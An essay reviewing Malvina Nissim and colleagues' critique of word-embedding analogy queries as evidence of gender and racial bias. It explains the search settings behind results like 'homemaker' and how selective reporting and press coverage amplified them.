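# Malvina Nissim's case against sensational reporting of AI bias findings

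## The disputed analogies and the paper that questioned them

Language software commonly stores each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, searched one such collection of numbers for a word to complete the analogy in their title, and the search returned "homemaker". The result became a classic example, inside and outside the field, of how computers absorb social prejudice from text. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, argued that this example and others like it are striking partly because of the search settings and partly because of choices made by the people who ran the search and reported the results. Their subtitle, "Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor", gives the result of a search with different settings.

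When the article came out, Malvina Nissim and Rik van Noord were computational linguists at the University of Groningen's Center for Language and Cognition, and Rob van der Goot had moved from Groningen to the computer science department of the IT University of Copenhagen. Their article is an eleven-page "squib", as the journal *Computational Linguistics* calls its short pieces. They released the code so that readers could rerun the queries.

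### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, learned from which words occur near each other in text. The idea goes back to linguists in the 1950s, who noticed that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with "ongchoi", a loanword from Cantonese. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach or chard.

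The embeddings in this dispute come from word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. It starts by giving every word a random vector. Then, at each word in the text, it shifts that word's vector slightly towards those of neighbouring words and away from those of randomly drawn words. Given "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it moves "apricot" closer to "jam" and further from, say, "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Bolukbasi's group and Nissim's both ran their main queries on a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which holds 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers for each. A word's position relative to other words carries the information, and no single number has a clear meaning on its own.

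Cosine similarity is the usual measure of that. It expresses how closely two vectors point the same way. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the vectors' lengths matters because frequent words tend to have longer vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, each vector counts how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

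This procedure does not distinguish facts about a word's meaning from prejudices about the people it describes. "Queen" ends up near "she" because queens are women, but if "nurse" ends up nearer to "she" than to "he", that reflects how people write about nurses. Researchers call the second kind of association, which matches a social stereotype, embedding bias. Debiasing means trying to weaken such associations by altering the embedding.

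### How an analogy query works

An analogy query has the form "A is to B as C is to X". The three given words are the input words, and the program finds the fourth by adding and subtracting their vectors. In the standard example, "man is to king as woman is to X", the calculation is king − man + woman. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves something like royalty without the maleness, and adding "woman" makes it female royalty. The result is a new list of 300 numbers that almost never matches any word exactly, so the program searches the vocabulary for the nearest word, which is "queen". In the same way, Paris − France + Italy lands close to "Rome".

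The standard formula for the search is 3CosAdd:

X = argmax over d of [ cos(d, C) − cos(d, A) + cos(d, B) ]

Here d stands for each candidate word in turn, and "argmax" means the candidate for which the expression in brackets is largest. For the royal example, the program looks for a word that is similar to "woman" and to "king" but dissimilar to "man". This is the same search as the arithmetic above if every vector has length 1, and programs usually rescale the vectors to that length. The cosine is then the sum of products, so the three terms combine into d · (B − A + C), and the result is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with B − A + C.

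The formula always returns the highest-scoring word, however badly it fits, because it has no way of returning "none of these". Most programs that use the formula add a rule against returning any of the three input words, and much of the later argument depends on that rule.

Mikolov and colleagues designed analogy queries to test embeddings. Each query had one correct answer, as in "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan" or "car is to cars as table is to tables". A high score was evidence that an embedding had captured something about language. Researchers later used the same queries to look for prejudice.

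### Two papers on removing bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues, at Boston University and Microsoft Research, wanted to show that embeddings contain gender stereotypes and to remove them. Besides the homemaker example, they reported the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse." They worried about the practical effects and imagined a search engine that uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science doctoral students at one university. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, the engine could rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the name.

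Their remedy starts from ten pairs of words such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. They subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair and look for the single direction that accounts for most of these differences, which they call the gender direction. They then take each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and remove the part of its vector that lies along that direction, so that the word is equally far from "he" and "she". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender.

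To test the result, they had the embedding generate 150 pairs of words analogous to she–he and asked ten American crowdworkers to judge each pair. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs before debiasing and in 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. For the query "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the debiased one returned "physician".

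Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method to race and religion, categories with more than two groups. They trained their own word2vec embeddings on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. They later removed their main example, the analogy in the title, from the paper's list of examples because they had entered the query behind it the wrong way round, but they did not change the title.

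They based their main measurement on cosine distance rather than analogies. They averaged the distance between words for the groups, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and words that should have no special tie to any of them, such as "violent". Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so a value of 1 means no association on average. The stronger of their two debiasing procedures raised the average distance from 0.892 to 1.009 for race and from 0.859 to 1.004 for religion.

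In both papers, the famous analogy illustrated a problem that the paper then proposed a technical method for solving. The debiasing procedures work on directions in the embedding and do not use analogies. The procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues would run the same way without the homemaker example, although part of their evidence that it succeeds comes from judgements of analogies. It was mostly the papers' titles that spread beyond the field.

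### What Nissim and her co-authors claim

Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings are biased. They call this a "truth" that they stand by, cite several studies that establish it by means other than analogies, and agree that the field should address it. They object to analogy queries as a way of detecting bias, and to how researchers have used them.

On the first of these, Nissim and her co-authors rely largely on earlier work. Tal Linzen in 2016, and Anna Rogers and colleagues in 2017, had argued that a query may succeed for reasons unrelated to the analogy. "Queen" is a close neighbour of "king", so a search that starts near "king" may return "queen" even if "man" and "woman" contribute little. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had concluded in 2019 that analogies are a poor diagnostic for bias in particular. Nissim and her co-authors add a point about what the questions mean. "He is to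 actor as she is to X" has an obvious answer, "actress", but "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" has none, unless it is read as a question about grammar, in which case the answer is "computer programmer" again. Anyone who calls "homemaker" a biased answer needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would be, and the people who posed such queries seldom gave one.

This is a good objection to measuring bias with analogies, but a weaker defence of the embedding, because a word's closeness to "woman" can be revealing even when the question used to find it was badly posed.

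The article's distinctive claim is that the way people used analogies distorted the picture of bias. Programs excluded certain answers, and researchers chose which queries to ask and which of the returned words to print. Nissim and her coauthors write that this has "exacerbated some possibly non-existing biases and perhaps hidden others". Their hedges are fair. They tested for exaggeration by rerunning published queries under other settings to see what changed. They give no worked example of a hidden bias, but they argue plausibly that a misleading test can misdirect the search for bias and the efforts to remove it.

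Language models have since replaced fixed embeddings of this kind in most uses. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) now covers embeddings in a single chapter of a volume called "Large Language Models". The results in this dispute are therefore historical, but the argument about how researchers select and report striking examples does not depend on the technology.

### From preprint to journal article

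The argument changed during revision, so quotations from different versions can give different impressions of it. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) posted *Fair is Better than Sensational* as a preprint on 23 May 2019 and submitted it to the journal within the week. In that first version, they used "fair" to describe a search that is allowed to return the input words, and they warned against seeking out biases for the sake of "sensational results".

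The revision of November 2019 and the journal article of June 2020 use "unconstrained" instead of "fair" for the same search. The new word is better because it describes what the code does, whereas "fair" assumed the point in dispute, and a search without the ban answers ordinary analogy questions much less accurately. Both versions also drop the separate warning, but they keep "sensational" in the title and the closing remarks.

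The revision also corrected a mistake about one of the criticised papers. Bolukbasi and colleagues had built a method that generates whole pairs of words, with a similarity threshold, δ, that limits how far apart the two words in a pair can be. The first version of the critique said the threshold excluded words that were too similar to the given one, when it actually excludes words that are too distant. The mistake was awkward in a paper about careless handling of method, but it was fixed before the article reached print. Nissim and her colleagues had also been in touch with the people they criticised, and in the journal they thank Thomas Manzini, Kai-Wei Chang and Adam Kalai for the exchange.

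The tone softened further between November and June. In November, Nissim and colleagues wrote that without great openness about method, "one can almost claim anything they desire". In the journal they only called transparency about methodology and implementation necessary. They also dropped a line urging readers to be "extremely wary" of how easily one finds biased analogies by looking for them. Their wording became firmer on one point, changing from "probably not the right tool" in November to "not an accurate tool" in the journal to describe the use of analogies for addressing bias.

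In every version, the authors deny that they mean to play down bias in embeddings. In the November revision, this denial is in the main text of the introduction, where they say they want analogies reported openly mainly because bias is real. In the journal article, it is in a footnote.

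## How search settings decide the answer

The original word2vec program, the widely used software library gensim and the code behind the homemaker paper all use a constrained search, which removes the three input words from the candidates before picking an answer. The query "man is to doctor as woman is to X" therefore cannot return "doctor", whatever the embedding contains. Nissim and colleagues changed the programs to allow unconstrained searches, which can return input words, and ran three well-known queries on the Google News embedding both ways.

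Nissim and her colleagues compared three formulas. The first, 3CosAdd, adds and subtracts the similarities between words. The second, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides them, so that one large term cannot decide the result alone. The third, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for generating pairs, works differently and is explained below.

| Query | Search | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul | Bolukbasi formula |
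|---|---|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to X | constrained | gynecologist | gynecologist | midwife |
| | unconstrained | doctor | doctor | gynecologist |
| he is to doctor as she is to X | constrained | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| | unconstrained | doctor | doctor | nurse |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to X | constrained | homemaker | homemaker | no answer |
| | unconstrained | computer programmer | computer programmer | schoolteacher |

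With 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, lifting the ban on returning input words makes every answer word B of the query. With the ban in place, the "doctor" analogy gives "nurse" for "he" and "she", but "gynecologist" for "man" and "woman", the pair people usually quote.

Nissim and her co-authors rightly argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not returning "doctor" when the program could not have returned it. But the unconstrained search gets most ordinary analogies wrong. On the standard test set, the accuracy of 3CosAdd fell from 0.71 to 0.21 once the search could return input words, and that of 3CosMul fell from 0.73 to 0.45. The first preprint breaks down the 3CosAdd result by type of question. Accuracy fell from 86% to 5% on plurals, and from 85% to 33% on family words such as "brother" and "sister", where the gender relation is beyond dispute.

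The ban on returning input words exists because an analogy traditionally has four different terms. The preprint lists several exceptions. For "Berlin is to Germany as Singapore is to X", the right answer is "Singapore", which the unconstrained search returns, with "Malaysia" next on its list. That success is less impressive because the search tends to return an input word whatever the question. For "beer is to drink as wine is to X", the right answer is also an input word, "drink", but the search returned "wine". Some later work reports both settings, as *Sentence Analogies* (2020) does for embeddings of whole sentences.

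### Why "king" comes back for "king"

A small calculation illustrates why this happens. It comes from none of the papers, except for the cosine of "man" and "woman", 0.77, which is from *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020).

Give every vector length 1, and call the step from "man" to "woman" o, so that o = woman − man. Its length is

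|o| = √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.77) = √0.46 ≈ 0.68

The search looks for the word closest to B + o. Word B itself scores B · (B + o) = 1 + B · o. A rival word D scores D · B + D · o. So D beats B only if

(D − B) · o > 1 − D · B

The left-hand side measures how far the step from B to D goes in the man-to-woman direction, and the right-hand side is the cosine distance between D and B. If D has a cosine of 0.50 with B, the right-hand side is 0.50 and the step from B to D has length √(2 − 2 × 0.50) = 1. The man-to-woman step has length 0.68, so the left-hand side is 1 × 0.68 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two steps. D scores higher than B only if cos θ is above 0.50 / 0.68, or about 0.74.

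Zhang and her co-authors compared the steps within ten gender pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, and found that their cosines with one another averaged 0.5. If even those steps align only loosely, an occupation will rarely reach the required 0.74. Words closer to B can qualify with a lower cosine, but a word with a cosine of 0.80 to B still needs about 0.47.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derived the same condition in general form in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They measured both sides of it for forty kinds of word relation in the Google News embedding and found that, on average, the shared direction was too weak to make up for the distance.

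The search can also return C instead of B. The formula treats the two alike, and B outscores C exactly when A is closer to C than to B. "Man" is closer to "woman" than to "doctor", so the answer is "doctor". In "debug is to debugging as scream is to X", "debug" is closer to "debugging" than to "scream", so "scream", which is C, outscores "debugging". In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the standard test set without the ban, using embeddings trained on web text and Wikipedia, and got C back in 93% of cases and B in 5%. Nissim and her co-authors write that B was the usual answer in their run of the same test. This is hard to reconcile with Linzen's count, since most questions in the test have the form of the "debug" example.

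The fact that an unconstrained search returns "doctor" is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The same search completes "man is to king as woman is to X" with "king" for the same reason, with "queen" in second place, but this doesn't show that the embedding represents "king" as a word for women. "Doctor" would come first whether its gender association were moderate or absent.

The preprint lists the unconstrained top ten answers to the doctor query in both directions. "Doctor" comes first both times, and the gendered difference appears only in the words below it. From man to woman, these include "gynecologist", "nurse", "pediatrician", "obstetrician" and "midwife". From woman to man, they include "surgeon", "dentist", "cardiologist", "neurosurgeon" and "urologist". Some of that difference concerns the gender of patients rather than practitioners, as with gynecologists and urologists.

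Fournier and her co-authors make this point more generally, with a better test. They asked whether the steps between correctly matched pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, are more parallel than the steps between shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing. A score of 0.5 is chance. For grammatical endings, the Google News embedding scored 0.85, so it contained the relation, yet an unconstrained analogy search answered only 10% of the corresponding questions correctly.

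### A formula with two more settings

The formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues starts from the two gender words alone, and scores every possible pair of other words. In the notation used so far, with A and C for "he" and "she":

S(B, D) = cos(A − C, B − D) if |B − D| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

3CosAdd adds closeness and direction in one score. This formula excludes pairs of words that are further apart than the similarity threshold δ, then ranks the remaining pairs by direction alone. The top-ranked pair is the one whose difference is most nearly parallel to the difference between "he" and "she".

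Bolukbasi and colleagues had a good reason to use a threshold. They report in Appendix A that without one, the best partner for the vast majority of words was "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than a random word. They set the threshold, δ, to 1, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of at least 0.50, and said that this value often worked well in practice. By comparison, random pairs of words in the embedding have an average cosine of 0.13, which puts them about 1.3 apart.

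"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" also restricts the vocabulary. It keeps the 50,000 most frequent of the 3 million entries, then drops any that contain capitals, digits or punctuation, or that have 20 or more characters, which leaves 26,377. Nissim and her co-authors point out that no reason was given for the number 50,000. The cutoff excludes "gynecologist", the 51,839th most frequent entry, and "computer programmer", the 57,255th. The table above therefore shows "no answer" for the query in the paper's title, because the paper's own formula cannot process it at the paper's own settings.

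To show how much these settings matter, Nissim and her co-authors fixed B as "doctor", A as "man" and C as "woman", and varied both:

| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
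| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

Nissim and her co-authors read the table as ranging from biased answers ("nurse") to one that is "not biased at all" ("doctors"), depending on settings that no list of correct answers could guide. A researcher who wanted "nurse" could indeed get it by lowering δ from 1.0 to 0.9. But "doctors" comes first only at δ = 0.8, where a word needs a cosine of at least 0.68 with "doctor" to qualify, and mainly because that threshold excludes most other words. Although the exact word changes with the settings, the lean towards women persists in the other 23 of the 25 cells, where the answer is "woman", a nursing or midwifery job, or a specialist in women's medicine.

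The word "doctor" appears nowhere in the table, even though these searches are nominally unconstrained. If D is the same word as B, their difference is zero and has no direction, so the formula gives the pair a score of 0 and ranks it last. "Doctor" does come back when δ is 0.5 or below, presumably because no other word is close enough to score anything. In the first table, then, the two rows for this formula differ because of the vocabulary cutoff, since lifting the ban on input words has almost no effect on its results.

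### Chang's reply

The first preprint treated the 2016 paper as if it had relied on 3CosAdd throughout. Kai-Wei Chang replied on Twitter on behalf of Bolukbasi and colleagues on 30 May 2019, a week after the preprint appeared. He wrote that their Appendix A had discussed the problem with 3CosAdd, and that this was why they had designed a different algorithm and experiment to support their claim.

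In Appendix A of their paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues state that the standard definition excludes the input word because it is often the closest word. They also object that the next closest word is often a near-synonym of the input word, in which case the method produces both an analogy and its reverse, with "he" and "she" swapped. When they compared the pairs each method generated, leaving out gendered words and pairs that both methods found, the standard arithmetic gave "petite–diminutive", "seventh inning–eighth inning" and "tripled–doubled", which are closely related but have little to do with gender. Their own method gave "petite–lanky", "volleyball–football" and "nurse–surgeon".

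The ten crowdworkers judged whether each of the 150 best pairs from the new formula made sense as an analogy and, separately, whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten accepted 72 pairs as gender-appropriate analogies, such as "queen–king", and at least five saw a stereotype in 29. At least 49 pairs got fewer than five votes on each question.

This list of pairs is much better evidence than a single query, because nobody chose "doctor" or "computer programmer" as a starting point and readers can see how many of the pairs were stereotyped. But the formula requires every pair to consist of two different words, so the experiment can show that stereotyped pairs exist but not how many occupations have no gendered counterpart. The 150 top-ranked pairs are also, by design, the most gendered ones available.

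Chang's defence does not cover the title. Nissim and her co-authors note in the journal article that the homemaker analogy came from 3CosAdd, the method judged inadequate in Appendix A. In their introduction, Bolukbasi and colleagues present the analogy as the output of "the same system" that solved the king and queen puzzle, but do not mention that this system could not have returned "computer programmer". That limitation appears only in the appendix, which most people who repeated the title presumably did not read.

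### Does closeness explain "homemaker"?

Zhang and colleagues go further than Nissim's group. They argue that "homemaker" came up because its vector is similar to that of "computer programmer", and that gender bias had nothing to do with it.

Their argument starts from the fact that "man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours. Because A ("man") and C ("woman") are so close, they largely cancel out in B − A + C, which leaves a result close to B. The answer should then be some word similar to B. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, far above the 0.13 of random pairs. They also enter "man is to apple as woman is to X" and get "apples", which nobody would call a gender relation. They repeated the exercise with 550 word pairs from the standard test set that have no connection to gender. The man–woman query produced the expected partner for 22% of all these pairs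 and 76% of the plural pairs.

Other results on plurals support Nissim and her colleagues. Linzen ignored A and B, took the nearest neighbour of the remaining word, and still got 70% of the plurals right. He even got 45% right by moving in the opposite direction to the one the analogy called for. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022), which used another type of embedding called GloVe, likewise reports that closeness mattered much more than the analogy did.

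"Homemaker" is not as close to "computer programmer" as "apples" is to "apple", which is about as close as two words can be. The 550 ordinary pairs had an average cosine of 0.62. If closeness alone decided the answer, one would expect "computer programmers" or another technical job. Zhang and her co-authors do not list the nearest neighbours of "computer programmer", so they never show that "homemaker" is the closest, and it would be strange if it were in a vocabulary of 3 million entries.

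With the input words banned, the 3CosAdd score of a candidate D has two parts:

cos(D, computer programmer) + [cos(D, woman) − cos(D, man)]

The first part is closeness and the second is the lean towards "woman". If another word has a cosine of 0.60 with "computer programmer", "homemaker" can score higher only if its lean is more than 0.10 greater. Zhang and her co-authors computed this kind of lean for about 48,000 words using ten gender pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053, so a lead of 0.10 is substantial. "Homemaker" is likely to have such a lead because it tops the 2016 paper's list of occupations nearest the "she" end of the she–he direction.

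Zhang and her co-authors suggest that the similarity between the two words is noise, because they see no obvious linguistic relationship and neither word is common. This is not convincing, because a cosine of 0.50 is more than three standard deviations above their average for random pairs. Both words also describe what a person does all day, which is an ordinary reason for words to appear in similar sentences.

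Nissim and her co-authors also criticize the pair-generating formula, which they describe as requiring a distance of exactly 1 and as "simply returning word pairs with a high similarity". The 2016 formula requires a distance of at most 1 and ranks the pairs that meet this condition by direction, so similarity determines which pairs qualify but not their order. "Homemaker" has a cosine of 0.50 with "computer programmer", which is right at the limit. Over the full vocabulary, the formula returns "schoolteacher" instead.

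"Homemaker" was probably a candidate because it is close to "computer programmer", and it probably ranked first because of its association with women. The closeness does matter, since "homemaker" fell from second place in the unconstrained list to 165th when Nissim and colleagues replaced "computer programmer" with "programmer". Reversing the query to "woman is to computer programmer as man is to X" would test the explanation directly. If similarity alone were responsible, "homemaker" should come up again. Neither group reports having tried this.

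## How striking examples were selected and repeated

Even with the search settings fixed, the person running an analogy query chooses which words to enter and which of the returned words to report. Nissim and colleagues argue that people often made both choices with a stereotype in mind. People entered "man is to doctor as woman is to X" far more often than the reverse, and if the first answer was bland, they could read down the list until they found a worse one. The main example is a paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias, which appeared in three versions that differed only in their analogies.

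### Three versions of one paper

For the first version of their paper, Manzini and colleagues meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X" but accidentally entered "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X". They looked through the top answers, found "police", and published the result as "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The search had paired Caucasians with crime and black people with the police. Nissim and her co-authors confirmed the mistake with Manzini and colleagues.

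In their preprint, Nissim and colleagues call this a strong sign that such searches are unsuitable for demonstrating bias. They have a point, because the uncorrected result could also have been read as prejudice. A reader told that the embedding links "black" with "police" might well think of arrests. If a query and its reverse can both count as evidence of the same prejudice, it is hard to say what result would have been evidence against it.

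The second version corrected the error and listed six analogies, and the third listed six others. Nissim and colleagues reran all twelve on the five embeddings that Manzini's group had trained. They used 3CosAdd, allowed input words as answers, and averaged each reported word's position over the five embeddings:

| Version | Query | Reported answer | Average position | First three answers in the rerun |
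|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | caucasian : lawful, black : X | criminal | 2.0 | lawful, criminal, defamation |
| 2 | asian : yuppie, caucasian : X | hillbilly | 5.0 | yuppie, knighting, pasty |
| 2 | black : killer, asian : X | engineer | 5.2 | addict, aspie, impostor |
| 2 | jew : liberal, christian : X | conservative | 2.0 | liberal, conservative, progressive |
| 2 | jew : journalist, muslim : X | terrorist | 1.6 | terrorist, purportedly, journalist |
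| 2 | muslim : regressive, christian : X | conservative | 9.2 | regressive, progressive, milquetoast |
| 3 | black : homeless, caucasian : X | servicemen | 211.6 | homeless, somalis, unemployed |
| 3 | caucasian : hillbilly, asian : X | suburban | 60.6 | hillbilly, hippy, hick |
| 3 | asian : laborer, black : X | landowner | 3.0 | laborer, landowner, fugitive |
| 3 | jew : greedy, muslim : X | powerless | 8.8 | greedy, corrupt, rich |
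| 3 | christian : familial, muslim : X | warzone | 7172 | familial, domestic, marital |
| 3 | muslim : uneducated, christian : X | intellectually | 16.6 | uneducated, uninformed, idealistic |

Three of the second version's answers hold up as top answers. "Criminal" and, in the query about Jews and Christians, "conservative" come second only to an input word, so they come first in an ordinary constrained search. "Terrorist" ranks even higher. Its positions in the five embeddings average 1.6, so they add up to 8, which means that in at least two embeddings it beat every other word, including "journalist". Someone still chose the query, but in those embeddings the answer did not depend on banning input words or choosing a word from further down the list. Nissim and her co-authors do not discuss this row, although it is some of the best evidence of bias in their table.

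The other three answers in that version look like cherry-picking. For "muslim is to regressive as christian is to X", the first answer after the input word was "progressive", roughly the opposite of the reported "conservative". "Engineer" fits a stereotype of Asian Americans, but it ranked behind "addict" and "impostor", which don't. According to the preprint by Nissim and colleagues, Manzini and colleagues openly stated that they had picked examples by hand from the top answers. However, readers could not judge those choices without seeing the other top answers.

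The third version is harder to explain. Four of its six answers fell outside the top ten under all three formulas that Nissim's team tried. Manzini and colleagues write that they built a set of analogies for each of five embeddings and kept those common to all five, to make sure that the examples were robust. But "warzone" had an average position of 7172, which is hard to reconcile with that method unless the lists they compared were enormous. Nissim and her co-authors could not tell which algorithm the group had used, so their figures are a reconstruction and do not prove that anyone searched thousands of words down a list for that answer. Still, a reader who tries the standard formulas on the same embeddings will not find the published answer.

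The printed format also hid which words the researchers had supplied. Manzini and colleagues set out their examples as pairs, with "jew → greedy" beside "muslim → powerless", under a caption about biases in analogies generated from the embeddings. In the reconstruction, the researchers entered "greedy", the insult to Jews, as part of the question, and the search returned only "powerless". Negative input words also tend to return negative neighbours, as when "uneducated" led to "uninformed" for Christians.

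The results of an analogy query can depend heavily on which half is posed as the question. In the preprint, Nissim and colleagues ran several of the second version's examples both ways on one of the Reddit embeddings. "Engineer" ranked 7th for "black is to killer as asian is to X", but "killer" ranked only 39th for "asian is to engineer as black is to X". The top ten for that second query began with "operator", "jockey", "technician" and "welder", and also included "thief". One could read that list as a shift from a profession towards manual trades, with one slur included. It is less shocking than "killer" and probably more informative about the embedding.

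### "Computer programmer" or "programmer"

"Homemaker" ranked second, behind only "computer programmer" itself, which the program could not return. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose only the question and printed the top answer it gave.

Nissim and colleagues test that choice by swapping in near-synonyms. They reason that if the analogy reflects a biased embedding, related words should show similar biases. "Homemaker" falls to 165th with "programmer", 13,374th with "coder", 26,117th with "developer" and 56,646th with "hacker". They find the same sensitivity in an example about race, where "lawful" falls from 13th to 40th when they replace "caucasian" with the more common word "white".

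The test shows that the famous answer depends on one particular phrase. It is weaker as evidence about bias, because it checks for the same word rather than for similarly gendered answers. 3CosAdd favours words close to the input word, and "homemaker" may be further from "hacker" than from "computer programmer". The preprint notes that "developer" has other senses, which would change which words are closest to it. The list of words ranked above "homemaker" for "programmer" would be more informative. If those words were mostly jobs that people associate with women, the bias would have survived the change of wording. Nissim and her co-authors give only the positions of "homemaker", and they left the test out of the journal article.

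### Rules for reporting analogies

Nissim and colleagues draw some rules from these cases for anyone who still wants to use analogies. Researchers should name the formula and the settings, including any ban on returning input words as answers and any cutoff on the vocabulary. Before calling an answer biased, they should say what an unbiased answer would have been, and if the program cannot return that answer, they should not ask the question. Anyone who reports the tenth-ranked word should also report the nine above it. In the preprint, Nissim and colleagues also recommend showing the top ten answers for the reversed query.

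These rules take little effort to follow, and they would have exposed most of the problems in the table above. Nissim and her co-authors break one of them in their subtitle, "Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor", which gives only one word from a list that continues with "gynecologist" and "nurse". They concede in the preprint that "doctor" alone is not a complete picture.

### How the homemaker example spread

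The press covered the homemaker paper within weeks of its going online in July 2016. Bolukbasi and colleagues list coverage on their paper's web page by the American broadcaster NPR, MIT Technology Review and the Daily Mail, whose headline began "Will robots be SEXIST?" MIT Technology Review's article, *How Vector Space Mathematics Reveals the Hidden Sexism in Language*, told readers to "ask the database" a question and gave "homemaker" as its reply, which makes the search sound like looking up a fact.

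The paper's own authors wrote some of the popular accounts. In August 2016 Adam Kalai described the work on the blog of the Social Media Collective, a group of social scientists at Microsoft Research. He wrote that he and his colleagues had written a short program to find the best "he is to x as she is to y" pairs, and he listed "computer programmer–homemaker" among its output. A Korean feminist website asked in the comments to translate the post and soon published the translation.

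A month later, Kalai's co-author told the story differently. In *Removing gender bias from algorithms*, Zou (2016) wrote that the group first entered "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to X", got "Homemaker", and only then had the system generate pairs automatically. This order fits the technical record better, because the pair generator's vocabulary left out "computer programmer". By listing the pair among the generator's output, Kalai made it look like stronger evidence than it was. But Zou mistakenly says the group trained the system on Google News, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues report that they downloaded an existing embedding. The World Economic Forum republished Zou's article on its website.

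NPR followed Kalai's version. Byrd Pinkerton (2016), in *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely*, presented "computer programmer" and "homemaker" as a pair the embedding produced when given "he" and "she". She left out the 150 pairs, the crowdworkers and the similarity threshold. She also made the practical danger sound greater. In the 2016 paper's example of John and Mary, the embedding only broke a tie between otherwise identical pages, whereas in the NPR story the résumés of female applicants "will wind up at the bottom of the pile". An association that breaks a tie between otherwise equal candidates is unfair, but it need not outweigh the rest of a résumé.

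Boston University did better in *Is Your Computer Sexist?*, a late 2016 article about its own researchers. It explained that ten crowdworkers had judged each analogy and that the researchers accepted the majority's view, though it did not say how many analogies the workers had judged stereotyped. Its examples were jobs: "architect", "financier" and "boss" for "he", and "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" for "she". The article called these the results of analogies, but they come from the paper's list of occupations furthest towards each end of the she–he direction. That list is sounder evidence because the ranking does not exclude input words as answers.

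Kalai, Zou, NPR and Boston University all failed to mention that the search behind the paper's title could not have returned "computer programmer". Kalai and Zou co-wrote the paper and knew this detail best, so careless journalism cannot be the whole explanation.

Outlets that retold other outlets' stories added further errors. Physics Today's *Weeding out gender bias in computer software* (2016), a summary of the NPR story, wrongly credited Kalai's group with developing word embedding. Language Magazine followed MIT Technology Review's explanation almost word for word, but wrote that the "he" occupations were "exclusively" boss, magician and philosopher. The paper had called them extreme, meaning they lay furthest in one direction.

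The example also remained in use after the critique. Celfocus's *Building fairer algorithms* (2022), an article in a technology company's magazine, told readers that common sense would complete the analogy with "computer programmer", then revealed that a standard system says "homemaker". Nissim and her co-authors had objected to exactly this reasoning two years earlier. To its credit, the article also gave the runner-up, "housewife", which suggests that "homemaker" was not an isolated accident.

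Researchers also repeated the analogies. Nissim and colleagues cite four computer science papers, an article on machine learning and democracy, and a 2018 comment in *Nature* by Zou and Schiebinger, *Design AI so that it's fair*. Zou also co-wrote the 2016 paper. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used the homemaker analogy in 2018, in a passage reproduced in slides hosted by ERCIM, a European research consortium. They concluded that word2vec's biases were likely to spread to any system using the embedding. That may be true, but one analogy is weak evidence for it.

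The most prominent repetition came in the summer of 2019, after the preprint was out, when Ming Zhou, then president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, showed biased analogies in the opening speech of its annual conference in Florence. According to Nissim and her co-authors, he took them from the second version of the Manzini paper, in which half the examples were not the top answer.

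### Did the repetition do harm?

Nissim and colleagues allege two harms: readers, especially those outside the field, usually cannot check such examples, and the examples may mislead people who search for bias or apply debiasing. Nissim and colleagues document the repetition with citations but measure neither harm. They base their claim that few people knew about the ban on input words on the responses they received after posting the preprint.

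The press accounts support the complaint about checking. Plenty of people could have rerun the query, since the embedding and the software were public and the Celfocus article linked to an online tool. But a tool built on the usual code doesn't allow input words as answers, so anyone who checked the homemaker analogy that way would have got "homemaker" and been reassured. Nissim and her co-authors made the missing check possible by putting a demo online that does allow input words.

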